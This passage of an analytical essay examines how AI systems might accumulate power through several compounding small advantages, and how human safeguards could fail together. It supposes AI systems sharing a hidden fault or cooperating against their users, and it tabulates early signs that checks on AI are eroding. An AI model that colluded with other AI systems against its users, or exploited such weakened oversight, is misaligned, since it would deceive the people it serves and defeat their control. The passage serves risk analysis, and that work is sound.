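An AI system with no overwhelming advantage in any one area might still gain a lot from several small advantages. Suppose it is 20 percent better than its rival in each of five areas: forecasting, persuasion, negotiation, speed and cost. In the lobbying example, one such advantage would give it a 55 percent chance of winning. If all five multiply, its force is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 times its rival's, and its chance of winning rises to 71 percent.

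The advantages multiply only if each improves a different part of the same effort and one party has them all. Better forecasting and negotiation would hardly help a company that was waiting for a permit.

Several of the barriers could also fail together, because human-led firms, rival campaigns and people who check facts would all rely on AI systems that do what their users want. All three protections would fail if most of those systems shared a hidden fault, or cooperated against their users as in Karnofsky's argument. Ownership, physical control and spending limits would be less affected, as long as people enforced them without relying on the same AI.

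| Scenario | Condition it needs | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI advisers keep pace | Human judgement still adds something to long-range decisions, and the advisers serve their users | Firms run entirely by AI earn more than similar firms whose human leaders use the same models |
| Rivals' advantages cancel out | Competing groups get equally good AI at about the same time and reach the same people | One group keeps winning, and its rivals cannot buy a comparable system |
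| Law, ownership and physical assets limit AI's power | The people who control them are hard to sway and answer to others | Officials and boards routinely approve AI proposals without checking them |
| People adapt | Warnings keep working after repeated use, and limits on AI survive competition | Warned users become as easy to persuade as others, or firms drop approval rules to save time |
| Small advantages stay small | They do not multiply, or different parties hold them | One party's share of money, contracts or votes keeps growing, although none of its abilities stands out |
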